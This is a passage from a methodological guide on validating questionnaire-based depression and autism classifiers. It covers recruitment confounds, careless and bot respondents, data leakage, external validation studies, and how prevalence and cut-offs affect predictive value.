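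The example tool's developers paid panellists who reported no diagnosis, which gave panellists with a diagnosis a reason to hide it. Such a panellist could deny the diagnosis to qualify and then play down their symptoms to match. The label and the answers would both be false but consistent with each other, so the developers would count the forest's classification as correct.

### Item order, gaps and completion time

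A question about suicidal thoughts may affect how someone answers the next question about hope, and tired respondents may give the last items less thought. Such effects do little to separate the groups if everyone sees the same order. But if the developers reordered the questions after recruiting the group members and before recruiting the panellists, order effects would differ between the two groups, and the forest could use that difference to classify people.

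Skip rules can cause larger differences. A web page might ask "How long have you felt this way?" only after someone reports low mood. Everyone else has a gap in their data, which software often fills with 0 or −1. Any real answer to the follow-up therefore reveals the earlier reply to the classifier, regardless of how long the low mood lasted. If that reply also went into the label, this is criterion contamination again. How analysts treat gaps can also change results a great deal. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* cites a US survey in which the estimated number of heroin users was either 232,000 or 701,000, depending on whether analysts filled in missing answers.

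The best evidence that classifiers exploit follow-up questions comes from interviews. DAIC-WOZ is a widely used collection of American interviews in which an animated character called Ellie asks the questions. A person in another room controls Ellie, choosing from 191 prompts. The depression labels come from the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the item on suicidal thoughts. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained two kinds of model on 107 interviews and tested them on another 35. One version of each model read only what the participant said, and another read only what Ellie said. The table gives their F1 scores, averaged over the depressed and control groups:

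| Model | Participant's words only | Ellie's words only |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, a language model | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph network, based on individual words | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The models did at least as well without the words of the person they were classifying. The graph network relied mostly on a stretch late in the interview, where Ellie asked follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". When Burdisso and colleagues deliberately exploited the shortcut, flagging people only if both versions of the graph network flagged them, the score rose to 0.90, the best text-only result on the collection at the time.

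Ellie's prompts carry real information because the operator was reacting to what people said. But a model that relies on them works only if someone has already noticed the signs of depression.

The test set was so small that the graph network's scores of 0.85 and 0.88 differ by only one person (five errors versus four). Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, extended the comparison to other data. On 116 Italian interviews with diagnoses supplied by clinicians, the Longformer scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participant's. On the official DAIC-WOZ test set of 47 interviews, though, it scored 0.53 from Ellie's words and 0.68 from the participant's, while the graph network still did slightly better with Ellie's. So models can exploit the shortcut, but it doesn't reliably help them, even on interviews from the same collection. *Can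 Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) treats DAIC-WOZ only as a benchmark for comparing models, not as evidence that a model is ready for clinical use.

The example tool could be separating fast respondents from slow ones instead of detecting their psychological state. Panellists who get a fixed fee have a reason to finish quickly, while group members may take their time over questions that matter to them. Completion time isn't an input to the forest, but rushing can affect the answers, for example when someone picks the same option several times in a row. If the developers added completion time as an input, cross-validated accuracy would probably rise, but the gain could disappear in a waiting room, where nobody is paid to answer.

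### Repeat respondents, fraud and language models

Someone with two panel accounts can take the survey twice and leave two very similar records. When the example tool's developers split their data for cross-validation, any two such records had a 90% chance of landing in different groups. The forest would usually have trained on one before classifying the other, so it could match the two records without learning anything about depression. The developers should look for near-identical answers and keep all records from one person or device in the same group.

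The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman found organised fraud, in which people bought and sold MTurk identification numbers on Facebook. Litman also found that apparent bots were often people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money. If such people joined only the paid panel, the forest could learn to treat poor English comprehension as a sign of "not depressed".

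Language models make this harder to detect. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested an automated respondent built on a language model. The respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials and gave mostly coherent answers on psychological scales, including the reversed items. A researcher relying on the usual checks would have accepted it as a careful human.

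How often this happens in practice is less clear. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an April 2026 preprint that checked about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and found that fewer than 1% were probably not written by a human. On MTurk, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. The survey company Prolific funded the work and built the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool. The suspicious responses were also inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so they probably came from scripted bots. The lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, said things were changing too fast to predict even a couple of months ahead, so these figures may already be out of date.

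Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a survey's checks is easier than keeping up a believable account on a panel that monitors its members. The distinction is fair, although Gordon is one of the reply's authors and Rothschild used to advise Prolific. The reply also distinguishes automated respondents from people who use a language model to help with their answers. Getting this kind of help seems common. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. People have less reason to do this on a page of 20 tick-box items.

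Suppose 160 of the example tool's 1,000 panellists were language models answering as healthy people, and the forest classified all of them as healthy. It would then have classified 780 of the 840 real panellists as healthy, which is 93%, compared with 94% for the full panel. The accuracy figure would hardly change, even though language models made up 16% of the healthy comparison group.

### Depression or the recruitment channel?

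Recruitment is the most serious problem for the example tool, because anything that distinguishes the depression support groups from the paid panel also predicts the label. Group members may recognise their own vocabulary in the items, and they are answering to help a cause, not to earn a fee. The forest may have learned to tell support-group members from paid panellists.

Cross-validation can't distinguish these explanations, but interviewing everyone could. Using the invented rates from earlier, suppose 30% of group members have recovered and 8% of panellists have undiagnosed depression. The following results would match the developers' table exactly, with 940 group members and 60 panellists flagged:

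| Recruited from | State at interview | People | Flagged by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression groups | Depressed | 700 | 679 (97%) |
| Depression groups | Not depressed | 300 | 261 (87%) |
| Paid panel | Depressed | 80 | 14 (17.5%) |
| Paid panel | Not depressed | 920 | 46 (5%) |

In this scenario, a recovered group member is about five times as likely as a depressed panellist to be flagged. The tool responds only weakly to depression itself, which raises the chance of a flag by 10 to 12.5 percentage points among people from the same channel. Patients in a waiting room all arrive through one channel, so these smaller differences are a better guide to how the tool would perform there.

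A cheaper check is to recruit members of online photography groups and train a new random forest to distinguish them from panellists using the same 20 items. If the two groups had similar rates of depression and the forest still separated them easily, the answers must contain information about where people were recruited.

The proper remedy is to recruit and survey cases and controls in the same way. The developers could invite every adult who attends certain clinics in a given month, have them all answer on the same web page for the same payment, and use interviews to determine who is a case. This would also give a more realistic mix of mild and severe illness. The design can still fail if cases reach the clinic differently from controls, for example if a therapist referred them after discussing their symptoms. People who decline to take part may also differ from those who agree.

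### Tests for survey artefacts

Attention checks are the easiest test to add, but one check is not enough. In Sarna and colleagues' sample, a single infrequency item caught 11.2% of participants, while four caught 24.2%. They estimate that 28% of the sample was inattentive and that each item caught an inattentive person only 39% of the time. Zorowitz and colleagues advise against the common alternative, an instruction such as "please select 'strongly agree'", because regular survey-takers have learned to look for it.

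Consistency checks compare answers to items that should agree or conflict, and can catch people who pass the attention checks. No single check catches every pattern. *Using a consistency check during data collection to identify invalid responding* mentions people who repeat one option down the page and others who click in diagonal lines. A measure of how erratic someone's answers are will detect random clicking but miss people who repeat one option. None of these checks reliably detects people who exaggerate carefully or answers written by a good language model.

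Once the developers have identified careless respondents, they should refit the classifier without them and report its accuracy with and without them. They should also refit it after removing the same number of people at random from the full sample, to check how much the smaller sample affects accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply only when the careless respondents are removed, that suggests the classifier had been using carelessness to make its predictions.

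A small fall is harder to interpret because the checks miss some careless people. In the worked example, one infrequency item that caught 39% of the 100 careless people would leave 61, of whom about 54 would pass the depression cut-off. More than half of the remaining "cases" would still be careless people. Four items that together caught 85% would leave about 13 careless people among the remaining 58 "cases".

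Excluding people can also make a sample less representative, and it doesn't prevent careless answers from people who use the finished tool. The web page should therefore include its own checks and return "no result" when someone fails them.

Another test is to train a classifier on survey metadata alone. For the example tool, the metadata are completion time, device type, time of day, number of unanswered items, web page version and order of arrival. This classifier should fail to distinguish the groups, with an AUC near 0.5. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely raise the AUC above 0.53.

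Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) ran such a test in *Label leakage through file headers*, training classifiers on non-medical information from public collections of breast X-rays. In their copy of one collection, the dimensions of the image files perfectly separated suspicious X-rays from normal ones. After that result, they decided to stop and investigate any later collection in which non-medical information gave an AUC above 0.60. They report age and similar characteristics but don't count them as failures, since a link with the disease may be real. A reviewer should treat sex the same way in depression data.

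The example tool would almost certainly fail this test. If its developers recruited the group members first, order of arrival alone would give an AUC of 1.0. That would prove that the two groups differ in ways unrelated to depression, but not that the forest used those differences, because its only input is the answers. The developers would next need to check the forest's accuracy among people with similar metadata, such as those who took two to three minutes on a phone. If hardly any group members were that fast, a fair comparison would be impossible.

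Passing a metadata test doesn't prove that the data are clean either, because the test can find only differences that someone recorded and thought to check. Part of a Chinese X-ray collection passed the tests Toufah and colleagues had planned, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.58. But when they then tried the serial number in the patient identifier, it predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.99.

To test for order effects, the developers can recruit new people and randomly assign them either the original item order or a newly shuffled one, keeping questions that follow a skip rule after the question that triggers them. If the unchanged forest does clearly worse on the shuffled version, it depends on the order. This test can't detect whether the forest relies on answering habits unrelated to order, such as agreeing with everything.

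### Why a feature-importance plot doesn't settle it

Developers often answer these worries with a feature-importance plot, a chart that ranks the inputs by how much the classifier relies on them. If low mood and suicidal thoughts rank highest, the classifier appears to be using the right information.

Carelessness can produce the same plot. Suppose the classifier in the worked example also uses an item about self-harm, with answers from 0 to 3, and 36 of the 900 careful people choose an answer above 0. About 75 of the 100 careless people would also do so, because three of the four possible answers are above 0. About two-thirds of the people who report self-harm would then be people who didn't read the question. The item would rank high because it identifies careless people, but a clinician would find the plot reassuring.

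Many plots also score one item at a time. A habit such as choosing the right-hand option slightly affects all 20 answers, so it may not make any single item stand out. Importance plots are therefore better for finding a shortcut than for ruling one out. Burdisso and colleagues could see the problem because the words their model relied on were Ellie's. In the example tool, every input is a respondent's answer to a reasonable-looking question, so a shortcut would be harder to spot.

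### Could the answering style be a symptom?

These tests may throw away real evidence. Poor concentration is one of the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9, and depression can slow people down, so erratic or unusually slow answers might be a sign of the illness. Excluding everyone who fails an attention check could therefore remove the most severely depressed people.

Zorowitz and colleagues tested whether depressed people fail attention checks more often, using 35 patients with interview-confirmed depression and 17 healthy people, some of whom took part more than once. Patients failed a check in 10 of 45 sessions (22%), and healthy people in 6 of 20 (30%). These results give no sign that depressed people fail more often, but the sample is too small to rule it out. Other conditions may differ. Jones (2023) links careless responding to alcohol use, and Zorowitz and colleagues warn that people with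 severe ADHD or acute mania may give answers that are indistinguishable from careless ones. They argue that clinicians should interview people who are too ill to answer a questionnaire accurately.

A developer can test whether answering style is a symptom of depression by recruiting a sample through one channel. If it is, completion time or inconsistency should help predict a blinded interviewer's diagnosis beyond what the content of the answers predicts. It should also distinguish depressed people from those who are merely bored, tired or poor readers. The example tool's data can't show that style is a symptom, because every difference in style between its two groups could come from how the developers recruited them.

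## Does it work on people unlike those it was trained on?

A classifier can pass every test for survey artefacts and still fail on new people, because patients differ from one clinic, country and decade to the next. Internal validation tests a classifier on held-out people from the same data collection, as the example tool's developers did with cross-validation. External validation tests the unchanged classifier on people recruited separately.

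Most developers run only an internal test. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* cites two reviews of psychiatric prediction models in which only 20.0% and 29.9% of studies included an external test. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a review from May 2026, found external tests in only seven studies.

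### How internal validation goes wrong

Cross-validation works only if the held-out people had no influence on the classifier. If they did, test data have leaked into the training, and the accuracy figure is too high.

Choosing the items before splitting the data is a common cause of leakage. Suppose 100 people, half of them labelled "depressed", answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. No classifier can do better than 50% on new people. But with so many questions, some will correlate with the labels by chance, and the best 20 will each have a correlation of about 0.27 in either direction. If the developers pick those 20 using all 100 people, and only then cross-validate a simple sum of the answers, they will get nearly 90% accuracy.

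As with the seventeen-question screen, developers have to repeat the selection in every round, along with any other step fitted to the data, such as filling in missing answers. In *Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) used some inputs that depended on percentiles of their sample. They recalculated the percentiles in each round and stopped treating results from before that correction as formal estimates.

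Leakage also occurs when the same person is in both halves of the data, which can happen when a panellist holds two accounts or a patient visits more than once. Duplicate records can be common. Mao and colleagues surveyed students at one Chinese university and tested their model at another. They removed 118 duplicates from 1,385 records at the first and 453 from 1,983 at the second.

Developers can also overstate accuracy by trying many models on one test set and reporting the best result. Suppose 15 algorithms each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the developers test them all on the same 100 people. Chance typically shifts a score by about four percentage points either way, so if the algorithms made unrelated errors, the best would score about 87%. Real algorithms tend to misclassify the same people, which makes the overestimate smaller. Schefft, Stuke and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction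 of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, avoided this problem with nested cross-validation, which uses inner splits of the data to choose the settings and outer splits to test the chosen model.

### Another year, another hospital, another kind of setting

*Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* distinguishes between testing a classifier on later patients, in other places and on different groups of people. A classifier can pass one of these tests and fail another, so "externally validated" means little unless the developers say which tests they ran.

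Testing on later patients at the same clinic mainly shows whether the patterns in the training data last, because the staff, forms and neighbourhood stay much the same. *Development and temporal prospective validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model for depressive symptoms in patients with flare-ups of chronic lung disease. When the researchers refitted it to later patients, the weight on quality of life changed from −0.91 to +1.00. They attribute this to stronger correlations among the inputs in the later group, and the sign did not reverse when they analysed quality of life on its own. Their explanation seems fair, but anyone who had taken the first weight as a fact about these patients would have been misled.

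Testing a model at another hospital brings in different referral habits and diagnosticians, and often a different population. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of a diagnostic model*, trained models to distinguish bipolar disorder from major depression using hospital records and blood tests. They split the data before choosing the inputs, which avoided the selection error described above. Their random forest had an AUC of 0.863 on held-out patients from the first hospital and 0.710 at a second hospital in another province. The other five algorithms also did worse there. Patients at the second hospital were about ten years younger on average and had fallen ill about eight years earlier in life. This may explain part of the drop, since age of onset and length of illness were among the model's three most important inputs.

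Mao and colleagues had a better result with a questionnaire. Their random forest used students' answers about topics such as smartphone use, sleep, body image and social support to predict who would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9. They then applied the model, unchanged, to 1,468 students at a second university. The AUC was 0.813, compared with 0.773 in cross-validation. The rise could easily be chance, but performance clearly didn't drop sharply. However, the two samples were fairly similar and the PHQ-9 was the label in both, so this result doesn't show how well the model would match interviews in a clinic.

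The hardest test is usually a move to another kind of setting, such as from a community survey to a specialist clinic. Even if the language and questionnaire stay the same, the cases may be milder or more severe, and the people without the condition may have other problems that look like it.

### Clear cases and healthy people

Suppose a classifier flags 98% of severely depressed people but only 60% of mildly depressed people. It clears 98% of healthy people but only 70% of people with another condition, such as an anxiety disorder. Its accuracy then depends heavily on whom the developers recruit:

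| Sample | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy people | 98% | 98% |
| Half the cases mild, half the non-cases with another condition | 79% | 84% |

The classifier is the same in both rows. The first row is typical of a case-control design, in which researchers recruit people known to have a condition separately from people thought not to have it. Comparisons of diagnostic studies across medicine have found that this design inflates accuracy estimates, especially when it compares severe cases with healthy people. The example tool has this kind of design, which is a separate issue from the effects of its two recruitment channels.

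### Seven questions for autism

The best-known dispute over this problem began in 2012, when Dennis Wall's group at Harvard Medical School tried to shorten two standard autism assessments. The Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised (ADI-R) is a 93-item interview with a parent or carer that usually takes two to three hours. In the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), a trained examiner plays and talks with the child for 30 to 60 minutes, then scores the child's behaviour using a list of codes.

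In *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism*, Wall, Dally and colleagues (2012) compared 15 algorithms on ADI-R answers for 891 people with autism and 75 without. The most accurate, a type of decision tree, used only seven of the 93 items and misclassified one of the 966 people.

The research repository that supplied these data also included people who had narrowly missed the criteria for autism and people with milder signs of it, but Wall and colleagues left out both groups. The labels also came from the ADI-R, so the tree was predicting the result of an interview from some of the answers given in it.

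They then tested the tree on two other collections. It correctly classified 1,975 of the 1,976 people with autism but misclassified 8 of the 17 non-cases. That specificity of 53% is little better than tossing a coin, and with so few non-cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 31% to 74%. Overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness because nearly everyone in the collections had autism. The tree was right about 99.5% of the time, but labelling everyone "autistic" would have been right about 99.1% of the time.

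Wall and colleagues point out that all eight misclassified people were on the autism spectrum according to the ADOS, and that five already had a spectrum diagnosis. This is a reasonable defence of the tree, but it also means the labels may have been wrong for almost half of the non-cases. The test therefore couldn't establish the tree's specificity.

To make up for the shortage of non-cases, they simulated 1,000 by sampling from the answers of 92 real non-cases, most of whom had been in the training data. The tree classified 999 of the simulated people as non-cases. It did the same for 938 of another 1,000 simulated people, whose answers were constructed to fall just short of the ADI-R's cut-offs. The abstract reports a specificity of between 93.8% and 99% for "real and simulated data", which omits the 53%.

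The group's ADOS study had similar weaknesses. It trained its classifier on 612 children with autism and only 11 without, and left out the middle category, "autism spectrum". Eight of the 29 codes were enough to classify every child correctly in cross-validation. The separate test data included no real non-cases, so the specificity of 94% was calculated entirely from simulated ones.

Wall's group later tested the eight-code classifier on a larger and harder sample of 2,616 ADOS score sheets, this time counting the middle category as autism (Duda, Kosmicki and Wall, 2014, *Testing the accuracy of an observation-based classifier for rapid detection*). Sensitivity stayed above 97%. Specificity fell from 94% to 77% against the original ADOS scoring and 84% against the revised version. These lower figures are more realistic because most of the 283 non-cases had joined the research after someone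 suspected autism or a learning delay. Two of the five data sources had also supplied the original training data, so some children with autism may have been in both studies. Only 18 of the non-cases had a clinical diagnosis to compare with, and the classifier labelled 15 of them as non-autistic.

In 2015 a team of engineers and autism researchers reran both of the 2012 studies, using a newer download from the original repository and a second data set with many more non-cases. Accuracy means little when nearly everyone has the condition, so they reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A rule that gives everyone the same label has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

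| People compared | Inputs | Original repository | Second data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADOS: autism and non-spectrum | Wall's 8 codes | 87% | 94% |
| | The other 21 codes | 95% | 95% |
| | All 29 codes | 96% | 99% |
| ADOS: the same, with the middle category added to the cases | Wall's 8 codes | – | 83% |
| | All 29 codes | 82% | 90% |
| ADI-R: autism and clear non-cases | Wall's 7 items | 99% | – |
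| ADI-R: autism and all non-cases | Wall's 7 items | 89% | 80% |
| | All items | 88% | 87% |
| ADI-R: autism and the middle groups only | Wall's 7 items | 78% | – |

The near-perfect ADI-R result replicated only for the easy comparison. When the team tried to separate autism from only the middle groups, balanced accuracy fell from 99% to 78%. In the second data set, Wall's eight codes performed 11 points worse when the middle category was added to the ADOS comparison.

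The ADI-R rows also show what can happen when researchers choose items to suit one data set. Wall's seven items did as well as the full interview in the original repository, but seven points worse in the second data set. The choice of ADOS codes was unstable too. When the team repeated the selection on the newer download, the algorithm picked nine codes, only five of which were among Wall's eight.

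The original repository had only 12 non-spectrum children for the ADOS comparisons, so the 87% is very imprecise. The team also built new trees from Wall's items in each round of cross-validation rather than testing the 2012 trees unchanged. This probably favoured the items, because each new tree could adapt to the new data, so it doesn't make the original claim more credible.

The team's most practical objection was that using fewer ADOS codes saves no time, because an examiner has to carry out the whole observation before any code is reliable. The ADI-R is easier to shorten because interviewers can ask many of its questions separately. But Wall and colleagues took all their answers from full interviews and never tested an interview with only the seven questions.

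### From the community to the clinic

A study in Taiwan, *Clinical correlates of errors in machine-learning diagnostic model of autism spectrum disorder* (2025), shows the effect of using the same questionnaire in a different setting. It used answers to the Social Responsiveness Scale, a questionnaire about autistic traits, from a clinical cohort of 1,203 autistic and 1,182 non-autistic participants and a community cohort of 35 autistic and 3,297 non-autistic participants.

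| Trained on | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical cohort | Clinical cohort | 91–95% | 93–94% |
| Community cohort | Community cohort | 91–100% | 89–96% |
| Community cohort | Clinical cohort | 65% | 95% |

Models trained and tested within the same cohort gave excellent results in both cohorts. But the community-trained model missed about 420 of the 1,203 autistic people in the clinical cohort. It was trained on only 35 autistic people, so it may have learned a narrow picture of autism. The cut-off could also have contributed, because sensitivity fell while specificity stayed high. A lower cut-off would have caught more autistic people but also caused more false alarms. Comparing AUCs would show how much of the loss came from the model ranking people less accurately.

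Whichever cohort the researchers trained the model on, the non-autistic people it flagged had more behavioural problems and more often had ADHD. The autistic people it missed tended to have fewer behavioural problems. Those the community model missed also had higher IQs, more aggressive behaviour, and fewer social and attention problems. Both models therefore seem to have relied partly on general difficulties that often accompany autism. That works reasonably well when most of the non-autistic people have few difficulties of any kind, but less well in a clinic, where many children have ADHD without autism.

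A reviewer should ask for this kind of error analysis whenever a classifier moves to a new setting. A clinic can estimate from a sensitivity of 65% how many people the model will miss, and can use the analysis to get some idea of who they are.

### Why models failed across schizophrenia trials

Predicting whether a patient will respond to treatment is harder than recognising an illness, so it is a severe test of whether a model works on new groups of people. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues used data on 1,513 patients from five trials of antipsychotic drugs. Their models had 217 inputs, including symptom ratings, psychiatric history and blood tests, and predicted whether a patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks.

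| How they tested the models | Mean balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| By cross-validation within one trial | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 54% | 2 of 5 |

Cross-validation removed much of the false accuracy, but the 60% is probably still a little high, because Chekroud and colleagues chose the best of 400 settings using the same splits that produced the figure. They offer three explanations for the poor results in new trials. Patients may have differed too much between trials, the trials may not have recorded the right information about enough people, or outcomes may depend on details of each trial. They add that all the trials used the same symptom scale and similar procedures, so models might do even worse in ordinary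 clinics.

Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, replied that the models had too many inputs for the number of patients. They took 18 trials from the same data archive and kept only 33 inputs: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient got a drug or a placebo. When they added 104 columns of meaningless simulated data, the balanced accuracy of a random forest fell from 61% to 53%. Differences between trials couldn't have caused the fall, because they had mixed patients from all the trials before splitting them for training and testing. Without the meaningless columns, a combination of five models reached 63%, and 68% on three trials not used in training.

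The reply shows that surplus inputs can produce a failure like the one Chekroud and colleagues reported, but not that they caused it. The results for the earlier paper's main type of model were within the range that Hieronymus and colleagues would expect with or without the meaningless columns. Hieronymus and colleagues also picked their 33 inputs partly because these had done well in previous and preliminary analyses, which may have helped a little in the 18 trials. The 68% balanced accuracy on the unseen trials is stronger evidence, but a model with that accuracy would still be wrong about nearly one patient in three if half of them went into remission.

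Other results also suggest that failure isn't inevitable. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models trained on either 594 people with established schizophrenia or 323 people in a first episode of psychosis. Each model predicted remission about as well in the other group (balanced accuracy of 63.5% to 65.7%) as in its own (62.4% to 69%). *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* reviewed four studies with external tests, and all four found a decline in performance. The decline was only 2.3% in one study, but in another balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% to 59.3%. Developers can't tell from an internal result how much accuracy, if any, their model will lose in a new group.

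### When parents answer instead of clinicians

A classifier can also fail when the people filling in the questionnaire differ from those who filled in the training data. Abbas, Garberson and colleagues (2017), in *Machine learning approach for early detection of autism*, describe a phone app from the company Cognoa, developed with Wall. They trained its questionnaire on ADI-R score sheets, which trained professionals had filled in after long interviews with parents. In the app, parents answer a short, simplified set of questions on their own.

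The researchers tried the app on 162 children at three American autism centres, where psychologists made the diagnoses. They compared several versions of the model, each adding to the one before:

| Version | AUC, cross-validated on clinicians' sheets | AUC on parents' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models for younger and older children | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Answers recoded by severity | 0.97 | 0.67 |
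| Summary scores added | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Up to 25% of children "inconclusive" | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The change of respondent was probably a large part of the problem. An interviewer can ask a parent for examples and knows what counts as unusual at a given age. A parent with a phone has to judge that alone, in under ten minutes. Abbas and colleagues warn that cross-validation cannot detect such differences, because all the data it uses come from clinicians. The non-autistic children in the training data were not obviously easier to tell apart from autistic children, since about 74% had another developmental condition, compared with 71% at the centres. But the two groups did differ in other ways, because the children at the centres had all come because someone suspected autism.

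The best way to isolate the effect would be to have clinicians complete the ADI-R for the same children whose parents use the app. The model could then classify each child once from each set of answers, and any difference would come from how the answers were obtained. A depression classifier trained on clinicians' symptom ratings would need the same check before it could be used with patients who rate their own symptoms.

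### Recalibrating, retraining and testing again

Developers can sometimes fix a poor external result without starting again. If the classifier still ranks people correctly but its probabilities are too high or too low, they can recalibrate it, which means adjusting its output without changing how it combines the answers. Recalibration may suit Mao and colleagues' model, which ranked students at the second university well but generally overestimated their risk. By a standard measure of error in probabilities, the model did almost no better for depression than giving every student the same 10% risk, and for anxiety it did worse than the equivalent uniform risk.

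Schefft and colleagues give an example with a continuous score. They predicted how many points depressed people would improve on the PHQ-9, using data from two trials of online therapy, and then tested the model on three other trials. In one of these, the predictions correlated strongly with the actual improvements but were wrong in size. The line that best fitted the results was:

actual improvement = −4.70 + 1.69 × predicted improvement

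A patient predicted to improve by 5 points would improve by about 3.8 on average, and one predicted to improve by 10 would improve by about 12.2. Developers could use this line to correct future predictions for similar patients. The correction doesn't change the order of the patients, so it can't help a model that ranks them badly.

Retraining is the fairer remedy when the ranking itself fails, as it did with the parents' answers. In *Multi-modular AI Approach to Streamline Autism Diagnosis in Young Children*, Abbas, Garberson and colleagues (2020) compared parents' answers about the 162 children with the clinicians' answers in the training data. They dropped the questions on which the two differed most (4 of 17 for younger children and 8 of 21 for older ones) and retrained the models on the rest.

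A retrained model needs to be tested on new people, because results from the people who exposed the fault were used to correct it. Abbas and colleagues had 213 new children, enrolled in 2017, and report that the improvement held up in them. For the parent questionnaire, however, their main results combine these children with the original 162, whose results had guided the changes. A reviewer should ask for the results from the 213 alone.

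A recalibrated questionnaire should also be tested on new people, though recalibration is less risky because it usually changes only one or two numbers. Even a new cut-off can seem more accurate than it is if the developers choose it and measure its accuracy on the same small sample.

The example tool's developers should finalize the forest and its cut-off before they test it against blinded interviews in ordinary clinics. They would need many depressed patients to estimate its sensitivity precisely. If the forest identified 80 of 100, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. Finding those 100 would take about 1,400 interviews if 7% of clinic patients had major depression. If the forest failed and the developers retrained it on those patients, they would have to test it again on new patients from other clinics before advertising a new figure.

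## How often would a result be right where the tool is used?

Suppose the example tool passed that test, with a sensitivity and specificity of 94% against blinded interviews in ordinary clinics. In most clinics, the chance that a patient it flagged was depressed would still be much lower than 94%, because that chance also depends on how common depression is among the people who use the tool.

### The effect of prevalence

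Call the share of users who are depressed p. The people the tool flags are a mixture of depressed people it has caught, who make up sensitivity × p of all users, and healthy people it has wrongly flagged, who make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Dividing the first group by the whole mixture gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

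For 10,000 users of the example tool, this gives:

| Share of users who are depressed | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,700 | 300 | 94% |
| 10% | 940 | 540 | 64% |
| 5% | 470 | 570 | 45% |
| 2% | 188 | 588 | 24% |

The first row matches the developers' sample but no ordinary clinic. Where 2% of people are depressed, three out of four people the tool flags are not depressed.

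The same calculation is quicker with odds. The tool flags 94% of depressed people and 6% of everyone else, so a positive result multiplies the odds of depression by 94/6, or 15.7, which is called the likelihood ratio. At 2% prevalence, the odds rise from 1 to 49 to 15.7 to 49, a probability of 24%, as before.

Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen made this argument to psychologists in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores*, published in 1955, the same year as the paper on construct validity that Meehl co-wrote. They pointed out that a valid test can make more mistakes than a rule that ignores the test. At 2% prevalence, the example tool is right about 94% of users, but calling everybody "not depressed" would be right about 98% and miss every depressed person.

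The table's figures are also optimistic, because they are based on sensitivity and specificity staying at 94% in every setting. In the last section's invented sample, which included mild cases and people with other conditions, the classifier's sensitivity was only 79% and its specificity 84%. At those rates and 10% prevalence, about 35% of its positive results would be correct.

Developers therefore need to know the prevalence among their actual users, which means interviewing a random sample of them. People who search online for a depression test are probably depressed more often than the general public, while employees whose company makes them take one are probably depressed less often. A positive result on the same test would then be right more often for the first group than for the second.

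### Choosing a cut-off

The example tool flags anyone whom more than half of its trees classify as "depressed". The best cut-off may not be 50%, because it depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

Kroenke and colleagues' PHQ-9 results from the first section can illustrate this. The last three columns add up the harm at each cut-off, counting a false alarm as 1 and a missed case as 3, 6 or 10:

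| PHQ-9 cut-off | Missed cases | False alarms | Miss = 3 | Miss = 6 | Miss = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 86 | 92 | 98 | 106 |
| 10 | 5 | 65 | 80 | 95 | 115 |
| 15 | 13 | 27 | 66 | 105 | 157 |

Of these three cut-offs, the usual one of 10 does the least harm only if a missed case is about five to seven times as bad as a false alarm. A clinic with few interviewers might well prefer 15, and one worried about suicide might prefer 9.

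Many developers avoid deciding how to weigh missed cases against false alarms by picking the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. When 7% of patients are depressed, one percentage point of specificity covers about 13 times as many people as one point of sensitivity, so this method still counts a missed case as about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers should say whether they intended that weighting.

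Developers also make a tool look more accurate than it is if they choose its cut-off on the test data. Suppose they test the forest on a group that includes ten depressed patients and set the cut-off at the lowest score among those ten. Sensitivity in the test is 100%. But an eleventh depressed patient would have a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below the cut-off, because any of the eleven is equally likely to have the lowest score. True sensitivity would average 91%. With 100 depressed patients, the test would overstate sensitivity by only about one percentage point, so the problem matters most in small studies.

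### Are the stated probabilities right?

Some tools report a probability instead of a yes or no. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often people have the condition. If a tool is well calibrated, about 70% of the people it scores at 70% have the condition.

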